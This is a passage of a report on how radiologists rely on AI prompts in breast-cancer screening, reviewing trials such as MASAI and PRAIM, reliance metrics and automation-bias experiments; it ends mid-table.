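# Clinician reliance on AI prompts in diagnostic imaging: effects on accuracy and recall

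## How AI prompts enter image reading, and how readers are scored

Software now analyses mammograms (breast X-rays), chest X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and flags possible abnormalities. It may mark an area, score the whole examination or display a message, each of which is an AI prompt. The reader, usually a radiologist but sometimes a radiographer or another specialist, interprets the image and decides what to do about the prompt. Much of the research concerns breast screening, in which readers examine large numbers of mammograms and find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

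The European Society of Breast Imaging treats the software as an optional aid. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, set out the society's position that radiologists may accept or overrule a finding without explaining why in their report. A prompt's effect on patients therefore depends on the software's accuracy and on how readers use its output.

### What the reader sees

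The simplest prompt is a symbol on the image. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) studied a system that put an asterisk over a possible mass and a triangle over possible microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can accompany early cancer. The symbol was larger when the algorithm estimated a higher chance of malignancy. Newer programs often outline the area and print a number next to it, on scales that differ between products. Mammoscreen, the program in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, scores each lesion from 1 (benign) to 10 (suspicious). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports on MASAI, a large Swedish trial that used Transpara, which scores each region from 1 to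 98.

Transpara also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all screening examinations at each level. A score of 10 places a woman in the most suspicious tenth, but it does not mean that she probably has cancer. If 60 women in 10,000 had cancer and all of them scored 10, 940 of the 1,000 women with that score would not have cancer.

Other programs display messages. One is Vara MG, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied at 12 German screening sites as part of the PRAIM project, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vara MG tags the least suspicious examinations in the radiologist's worklist as "normal". For the most suspicious examinations, it displays a "safety net" alert, but only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area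 and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

Computer-aided detection has been in approved use on mammograms since 1998, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019). Older systems mostly searched for image features that engineers had chosen in advance, and readers had to dismiss many false prompts. Today's deep-learning systems learn their features from large collections of labelled images (more than two million for Vara) and can grade a whole examination as well as mark a spot.

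### How a threshold turns a score into a prompt

The software computes a continuous score and shows a prompt when that score passes a threshold. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the program Insight MMG scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100. Each examination received the highest score found in any of its four standard views, and the threshold for flagging it was 40. An examination scoring 41 was therefore flagged and one scoring 39 was not, although their scores were almost the same. The researchers chose 40 because an earlier study had found that the software's specificity at that threshold matched the average screening radiologist's.

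Lowering the threshold for a prompt catches more cancers but also produces more false prompts. Gilbert and colleagues set the threshold so that the software marked about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At that setting, it also made an average of 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per four-film examination.

One product can have several thresholds. Vara MG uses two models, each with an output between 0 and 1. One, tuned for high sensitivity, tags about 60% of examinations as normal. The other, tuned for high specificity, triggers the safety net on about 1.5%. The remaining examinations carry no message. In MASAI, marks were available only on examinations with a score of 8 or more, and only for regions that scored above 42, because too many marks might disturb the reading or lead to more false alarms.

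Who chooses the threshold, and on what data, varies considerably. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, which used vendors' default settings, values fixed beforehand on outside data, or values chosen to hit a target such as excluding half of all examinations. One study chose its threshold on the same cases it used to test the software, which makes the result look better than it should. Accuracy figures for a product mean little without the threshold. For example, a Danish study in the review applied two thresholds to the same version of Transpara, about 9.57 to match human sensitivity and about 9.71 to match human specificity.

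### When the prompt reaches the reader

In the most direct arrangement, the reader can see the AI prompts while reading the image, either as marks displayed with it or as scores and heat maps called up on demand. The reader does not have to form a separate judgement first.

Alternatively, the reader interprets the examination unaided and only then opens the prompts. Gilbert and colleagues had their readers note any abnormalities on a form before they saw the marks. In MASAI, readers also saw the marks only after a first reading, but the examination score was visible in the worklist and on the monitor from the start. In PRAIM, radiologists could likewise see the "normal" tag before they opened the images. In such systems, readers make the "first unaided reading" without marks showing where to look, but they may already have seen the AI's assessment of the whole examination.

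Software can also take the place of a human reader. Many European programmes use double reading: two readers interpret each examination, and a discussion (consensus) or a further reader (arbitration) often settles disagreements. When AI serves as one of the two readers, a score above a set threshold counts as a positive reading. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* modelled this on Norwegian data, with one threshold set so that the software selected 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist. Software can also be added as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI result, and an examination that scored above the threshold went to the consensus conference even if neither had selected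 it. Radiologists at the conference then had to decide how far to rely on a flag that no colleague had raised.

The last arrangement is triage, in which the score determines how many people read the examination. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. In some simulations reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues, the software clears low-scoring examinations with no human reader. EDITH, a British trial planned to include 660,000 women, is designed to compare ordinary double reading with triage and with AI in place of the second reader. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), specifies that at least one person will look at every examination.

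Programmes can combine these arrangements. MASAI used triage, marks and visible scores together, so its results measure their combined effect, not the effect of the marks alone.

### Scoring the reading

To score a reader, researchers must know who had the disease. Tests soon settle this for women who are recalled (called back for further examination), but it takes longer for the others. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, also count cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, which is one reason trials follow women for years to count them.

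The formulas use four counts. True positives (TP) are women with cancer who are recalled after the reading, and false negatives (FN) are women with cancer who are not. False positives (FP) are women without cancer who are recalled, and true negatives (TN) are women without cancer who are not.

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Without AI prompts, readers recall 300 women, 45 of whom have cancer. With prompts, they recall 340, 50 of whom have cancer. The example assumes that every missed cancer is diagnosed before the next screen.

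| Measure | Formula | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 45 / 60 = 75.0% | 50 / 60 = 83.3% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,685 / 9,940 = 97.4% | 9,650 / 9,940 = 97.1% |
| Recall rate | (TP + FP) / all screened | 300 / 10,000 = 3.0% | 340 / 10,000 = 3.4% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | TP / (TP + FP) | 45 / 300 = 15.0% | 50 / 340 = 14.7% |
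| Interval cancer rate | interval cancers / all screened | 15 / 10,000 = 1.5 per 1,000 | 10 / 10,000 = 1.0 per 1,000 |

With the prompts, readers detect five more cancers and recall 35 more women without cancer for tests. The recall rate rises by more than an eighth, but specificity falls by only about 0.35 percentage points because its denominator is all 9,940 women without cancer. In a programme of this size, one percentage point of specificity represents about 99 women without cancer.

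In machine learning, "recall" is another name for sensitivity, so an engineer would say that the unprompted readers had a recall of 75%, while a screening manager would say that their recall rate was 3%. Higher recall is desirable in the machine learning sense but usually undesirable in the screening sense. This report uses the screening sense from here on.

### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that the two do not always match, since someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it merely because it tends to confirm their own opinion. In an experiment outside imaging, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between people's scores on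 a trust questionnaire and how far they followed the AI's advice. Surveys of radiologists' confidence in their software are therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

Measuring reliance requires comparing the decisions the same reader makes with and without the prompt. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes access to the person's prediction from before they saw the recommendation. If the prompt appears only after a first reading, that prediction is on record. If prompts are visible from the start, researchers can have each reader interpret the same cases twice. In the Mammoscreen study, twelve radiologists read half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves after a four-week break. A weakness of this method is that readers sometimes change their minds between two readings of the same image even without a prompt.

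When a reader's first decision differs from the AI result, four outcomes are possible. For a choice between two options, such as recall or no recall, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines them as follows.

| | Reader changes to match the AI | Reader keeps the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reader's first decision wrong | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance ("incorrect self-reliance") |
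| AI wrong, reader's first decision right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

In screening, a reader who over-relies on AI may recall a healthy woman because of a false prompt, which lowers specificity, or drop a correct suspicion because the software flagged nothing (an AI miss), which lowers sensitivity. An alert that appears only after a negative reading, like Vara's safety net, can push the reader only towards recall, while a "normal" tag can push the reader away from it. Automation bias is the tendency to give the AI's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation neglect is the tendency to give it less.

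Two ratios summarise the table. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses them under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

A reader who always gives way to the software scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

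Agreement with the AI cannot replace these ratios. Suppose two readers each initially disagree with the software on 100 examinations, and the software is right on 70 of them. One reader switches to the software's answer on 50 of those 70 and never when it is wrong. The other switches on 35 of the 70 and on 15 of the 30 where the software is wrong. Both end up agreeing with the AI on 50 examinations, but the first makes 80 correct decisions and the second makes 50, the number expected from tossing a coin.

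Agreement also counts cases in which the software changed nothing. In PRAIM's AI group, the safety net triggered on 3,959 examinations, but the alert appeared on only 2,233 because the radiologist had already found the others suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the alerts they saw. Cancers among the rejected alerts may take two or three years to surface, so this rate could reflect good judgement, over-reliance or neglect. Accurate readers can also have a low acceptance rate. In the invented programme, software that flagged 54 of the 60 cancers and 5% of the other women would produce 497 false flags, so a reader who dismissed nine flags in ten could be right nearly every time.

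Most experiments that use such measures tested novices rather than clinicians, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Researchers still disagree about the balance between the four outcomes for radiologists. Gommers and colleagues, who completed the MASAI trial, hold that AI support improves reading by helping radiologists find more cancers without losing specificity. Others hold that readers follow prompts too readily, so the software's false prompts and misses become the readers' own errors. Still others hold that readers give the software too little weight and reject correct prompts that would have improved their decisions.

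## The view that prompts improve screening

Kristina Lång, the Lund University radiologist who led the MASAI trial, and her colleagues hold that AI prompts help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss, and that radiologists can dismiss false prompts. They start their argument with cancers that were visible on mammograms two radiologists had cleared, citing retrospective studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screen. In other retrospective studies, the AI software Transpara gave the earlier mammogram its highest score, 10, in 45% of interval cancers. A high score does not guarantee that the software marked the right spot or that a radiologist would have agreed with it, so these figures show that screening could improve, but not how much prompts would improve it.

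The score may also change how carefully people look. Readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rarer, according to Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who commented on a later study of prompts (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). Cancer is very rare in screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain that they designed MASAI to create a "beneficial bias". Knowing that a batch of examinations contains few cancers should lead a radiologist to recall fewer healthy women, and knowing that it contains many should help the radiologist miss fewer cancers. On this view, it is fine for the software to sway a reader, provided that the score deserves the weight the reader gives it.

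False prompts do little harm if readers reject them, and readers in the MASAI trial rejected many. The software labelled 655 examinations "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the final decision must stay with radiologists, because they keep false positives low by discarding wrong flags.

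### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. Assignment came after the mammogram, so neither the women nor the radiographers who took the images knew the group. The 16 radiologists who read the images did know, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read.

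In the AI group, only examinations with a score of 10 went to two readers, and readers could see marks only on those scoring 8 to 10. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, below the expected 10%, so about 93% of women had a single reader.

Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity in 2026, after at least two years of follow-up. The other figures below come from Hernström and colleagues.

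| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
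| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44.2% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, and 76 of those extra recalls correspond to extra cancers.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis. The extra cancers in MASAI included both more and less aggressive types. Radiologists in the AI group found 226 invasive cancers of 20 mm or less, compared with 168 in the control group, and 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6. They found no more low-grade in situ cancers, the abnormal growths confined to the milk ducts that are most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was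 in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 compared with 67).

The gain was smaller in the first 80,000 women, among whom radiologists with AI support found 20% more cancers than the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more as the results of recalls came back. Chance could also explain the change, since the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap almost entirely.

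### Why MASAI does not prove a fall in interval cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saving in work. AI-supported screening would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

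The confidence interval includes 1.00, so the trial did not prove a reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial could not settle the matter because the observed difference of 11 cancers was smaller than its standard error of about 13. That standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts, √(82 + 93).

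Some accounts of the trial left out the uncertainty in its interval cancer result. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, introduced the result as a significant decrease in interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented a 12% reduction as an achievement of the trial. A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the p-value was 0.41, so if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about four times in ten.

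The rise in sensitivity, by contrast, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The two results are compatible because of how the researchers calculated sensitivity, which was 338 / (338 + 82) in the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93) in the control group. The AI group had 65 more known cancers in total, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of the 65 probably have counterparts in the control group that will be found at a later screen. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance may account for some, but all of them raise measured sensitivity. Even with 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from extra detection and only a third from fewer interval cancers.

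Some evidence suggests that the extra detection matters to patients. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive molecular types (43 against 59). They presented these counts as descriptive, not as hypothesis tests. Later screening rounds would be more informative, because if AI support helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, they should find fewer advanced ones in the next round. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who called the results favourable by every metric, told Hall that the study covered only one round and that it is unclear whether the benefits will last.

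The setting also limits how widely the result applies. All the women lived in one part of Sweden, where radiologists recall only about 2% of those screened, and the trial used one brand of mammography machine and one AI product. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram, so a comparison with double reading provides little evidence of what prompts would add there.

### PRAIM and the choice to use AI

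In PRAIM, the German project described in the previous section, two radiologists read every examination whether or not they used AI. That makes it a closer test of prompts than MASAI, but it did not randomly assign women to groups. Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023 and analysed the results of 461,818. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. An examination went into the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it in that viewer. Only one reader did so for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the group.

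The raw and adjusted results differ a good deal.

| Outcome | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and its recall rate was 2.5% lower (interval 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The favourable recall finding depends on the adjustment, since the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher before it.

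The results needed adjusting because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing a viewer. Some preferred to read tagged examinations in the AI viewer and the others in their usual one, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag or would have received one, against 53.3% in the control group. The control group had more suspicious examinations and so more cancers to find, which made AI support look less useful than it was.

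Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this using overlap weighting. They estimated each examination's propensity score, *e*, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group given the radiologists who read it and the software's assessment. Each examination in the AI group then received a weight of 1 − *e*, and each one in the control group a weight of *e*, so examinations that were almost certain to end up in one particular group contribute very little to the comparison. For example, if two radiologists put 80 of every 100 normal-tagged examinations into the AI group, those 80 count for 0.2 each and the other 20 for 0.8 each, giving both groups a total weight of 16. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of radiologists and of AI assessments.

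The weighting explains why the detection results shifted in the AI group's favour. The change in recalls is harder to explain, because giving the AI group its fair share of suspicious examinations should have raised its recall rate. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who recall many women used the AI viewer more often, and that the weighting corrected for this.

The researchers checked the adjustment in several ways. Adding age, screening round and breast density to the model left the detection result at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo analysis that replaced the AI with a fake intervention, so any remaining difference would point to uncorrected bias. The difference was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several per cent could remain. Stefan Bunk, who shares first authorship of the study, works for Vara, which makes the software.

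The safety net gives more direct evidence of what a prompt can do. Of the 1,077 alerts that radiologists accepted, 541 led to a recall and 204 to a cancer diagnosis. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven across the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may slightly overstate the benefit, because a second radiologist also read each examination and could have flagged some of the cancers without the alert. Still, 204 cancers in 260,739 women is 0.8 per 1,000, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups.

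Radiologists also overruled the software by recalling 1,905 women whose examinations it had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. This supports the claim that readers keep their own judgement, though they recalled about 95 women for each cancer found.

The extra cancers found in PRAIM raise more concern about overdiagnosis than those found in MASAI. In PRAIM, detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a change that chance could explain. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding these in situ cancers prevents later invasive ones.

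### An extra reader in Hungary

MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian breast screening provider, introduced AI so that it could only add recalls. Two radiologists read each examination without AI. A program called Mia then analysed the images. If it flagged an examination that both radiologists had cleared, another radiologist looked at it with the suspicious areas marked and decided whether to recall the woman.

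The clinic ran a pilot at four sites in 2021 and began routine use in July 2022. Across 25,065 examinations in the pilot and the first seven months of routine use, the software flagged 2,210 that the two radiologists had cleared. The additional readers recalled 70 of these women, and 24 had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by about 7%. They dismissed 97% of the flags, so a flag alone was probably not enough to make them recall a woman.

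In routine use, the clinic found 0.7 extra cancers per 1,000 women, down from 1.4 in the pilot. It had raised the threshold to keep the workload manageable, and one additional reader now reviewed each flagged examination instead of three. Eleven of the 48 extra recalls in routine use found cancer, a slightly higher proportion than among ordinary recalls.

The clinic recorded each woman's result from ordinary double reading before using the software's flag, so the self-selection problem in PRAIM did not arise. But the additional readers were very experienced, reading an average of 25,000 examinations a year. A third reading by someone that experienced might find some cancers without any software, and the clinic had no comparison group to test this.

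Hernström and colleagues contrast MASAI's 29% gain with gains of 4 to 5% in Hungary's routine use and in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. They suggest that the software or its timing may explain the difference, since MASAI's radiologists had the AI information while reading and not only at a later review. The comparison with Hungary is weak evidence for either explanation. Before the software contributed anything, Hungarian radiologists were recalling 7.7% of women and finding 14.9 cancers per 1,000, about three times the rate in MASAI's control group. Radiologists who recall so many women probably leave fewer visible cancers for software to find.

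### What prompts do to visual search

If prompts work by drawing the eye to a lesion, they should change where radiologists look. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025). Twelve breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, 75 of them from women with cancer, with and without Transpara, in a newer version than the one used in MASAI.

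With AI support, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. It summarises performance across all possible cut-offs for recall. At the cut-off the radiologists used, sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time hardly changed, at about 30 seconds per examination.

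With AI, radiologists looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but they did not look at it any sooner. Their first look came after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues suggest that the radiologists first searched in their usual way and turned to the marked areas only after clicking a button to show the marks. In this experiment, prompts seem to have helped readers mostly by making them look longer at suspicious areas, and less by helping them find those areas.

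Readers also looked at less of the breast, with the share of its area covered by their gaze falling from 11.1% to 9.5%. Gommers regards this as efficient. In an interview for RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, she said that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them take a second look. She also warned that relying too much on wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary recalls. A narrower search helps if the marks are in the right places, but if the software misses a cancer, readers may never look at that area.

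Radiologists might search differently in practice. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. With cancer that common, readers had good reason to study each mark closely, but they might only glance at marks in real screening, where almost all of them are false.

### Separating the prompts from the change in readers

The main objection to using MASAI as evidence for prompts is that the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw. The control group had two readers and no AI information. In the AI group, most women had one reader, who saw a score and sometimes marks. A difference between the groups could come from the prompts, the new division of work, or both. The groups also differed in smaller ways. Radiologists with two years' experience or less could not read the single-reader examinations, and only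 readers in the AI group were instructed to recall "extra high risk" women.

The trial's defenders can reasonably reply that removing a reader should lower detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations, yet detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000. Something in the AI-supported procedure must have more than offset the loss of the second reader, unless the increase was due to chance, which a p-value of 0.0021 makes unlikely. A screening programme that adopts the whole procedure may not need to know which part raised detection.

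The reply makes it likely that AI information helped, but it does not show which information did. The radiologists saw the examination score from the start, and MASAI's worklists separated the examinations for double reading from the rest. Knowing that a woman was in the top group may have made both of her readers more careful, even if neither switched on the marks. A clinic that adds marks but keeps its present readers therefore cannot assume it will get MASAI's 29% gain. PRAIM and the Hungarian clinic were closer to that situation, and their gains were smaller.

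The British EDITH trial will answer part of the question. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. According to the ISRCTN registry, each centre's clinic days will be randomly assigned to double reading, AI as the second reader or triage, so radiologists, unlike those in PRAIM, will not be able to choose which examinations they read with AI.

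In the group where software replaces the second reader, a person reads first, so the trial will show the effect of replacing a human reader without influencing the first reading. In the triage group, readers know the AI result, and examinations with very high scores always go to arbitration. The researchers will compare each AI procedure with standard reading, looking for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Results on interval cancers will come after three years of follow-up.

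EDITH will also test more than one product. Sian Taylor-Phillips, a professor of population health at the University of Warwick, told LBC in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial* that the team had tested four AI systems for accuracy. Each centre will use one approved system, chosen at random, so a good result would depend less on a single manufacturer's product than MASAI's result did.

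No group in EDITH adds prompts while keeping two human readers for every examination. If the triage group does better than standard reading, the cause could be the information on the screen, the choice of which examinations get a second reader, or the automatic arbitration. The researchers plan to record reader behaviour, including how performance varies with experience, time on task and the software's threshold, which may help identify the cause. To isolate the effect of prompts, a trial would have to keep the number of readers the same and randomize only whether they see prompts.

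## The view that readers follow prompts too readily

MASAI and PRAIM compared totals, such as cancers found and women recalled. The number of cancers found can rise even if prompts cause readers to miss some they would have found on their own, as long as the prompts help them find a larger number of others. Researchers who worry about automation bias look for these missed cancers by separating the cases the software got right from those it got wrong and studying what readers do when it is wrong.

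Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that the clinician and the model should be evaluated as a pair. He says the model can't be judged by its own sensitivity and specificity, because its output changes how the clinician reads images. He adds that readers notice their own fatigue but not their automation bias.

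Readers who rely too much on the software can make two kinds of error. Acting on a false prompt is an error of commission, and missing a cancer because no prompt appeared is an error of omission. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) credit both terms to Mosier and colleagues, who also named automation bias.

Further tests soon show that a prompt was false, but when a missed cancer is eventually found, nobody may connect it with the AI's failure to mark it. Readers therefore get far more practice at doubting prompts than at doubting the absence of one.

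### The early British experiments

The first evidence of omission errors in mammography came from a group at City University in London, most of whom worked on software reliability. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, treated the reader and the software as two components of one system. Such a system misses a cancer when both components fail:

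P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses, given that the software misses)

If prompts make the last term larger, the reader becomes a weaker safeguard in exactly the cases that need one.

Alberdi and colleagues began with data from a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection (CAD) program. Fifty readers interpreted 180 cases with and without its prompts. Their average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly, but individual readers changed their minds about recall in roughly 28% of decisions. Readers who were unsure about a normal case tended to move towards "no recall" with CAD. The researchers suspected that the absence of prompts had reassured these readers, but acknowledged that the changes might have been random.

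The program had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few for the analysis the researchers wanted, so they assembled 60 new cases. These included 30 cancers, of which the program had missed 20. It had put no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the original trial interpreted the set with prompts, unaware that the program would do much worse than before. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using prompts in the trial.

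The new cases might simply have been harder, so the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without prompts. These readers averaged 68%.

| Type of case | Number | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
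| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The difference was largest for unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, judging by the comments of experienced readers who knew where to look. With those six excluded, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

The main weakness is that different people read under the two conditions, without random assignment. The group with CAD also did somewhat worse on the correctly marked cancers and somewhat better on the normal cases, so it may simply have been less inclined to recall. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects that general difference, the missing prompts account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. Even that estimate may be too high, since correct marks should have helped the CAD group and narrowed the nine-point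 gap.

An American study described in Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Doctors identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, while their sensitivity for marked cancers hardly changed (82.7% and 83.1%, respectively).

The London group later reanalysed the original trial to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in the average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) estimated the effect of CAD separately for different readers and cases. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Six readers is a very small sample, but the result casts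 doubt on the assumption that skill protects against bad prompts.

### How a missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer

One possible mechanism is that readers search less. Psychologists had already linked omission errors in simulated aviation tasks to a loss of vigilance, and Alberdi and colleagues thought that readers might likewise stop searching an unmarked mammogram too soon. The eye-tracking results in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* fit this idea, since radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast.

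Alternatively, the reader may see the abnormality but become less suspicious of it because the software has not marked it. CAD's designers meant it to help readers notice abnormalities, not to help them judge whether a visible one was cancer, but readers could easily use it for both. Suppose a program puts at least one mark on 90% of examinations with cancer and on 75% of those without. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, while the absence of marks multiplies them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. When a program marks so many examinations, the absence of marks is more informative than their presence, and readers may well learn this from experience.

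A reader may also assess the image as before but change the threshold for acting on it. The clearest sign of this comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment in which residents (doctors in specialist training) assigned each case a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, and separately chose what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%.

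Hiding the prompts until after a first reading might protect a reader who has stopped searching, but it would not protect one who sees the lesion and then dismisses it.

### Wrong suggestions from a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow suggestions from a fictitious AI system presented as real. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with its help. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For the next 40, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

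| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
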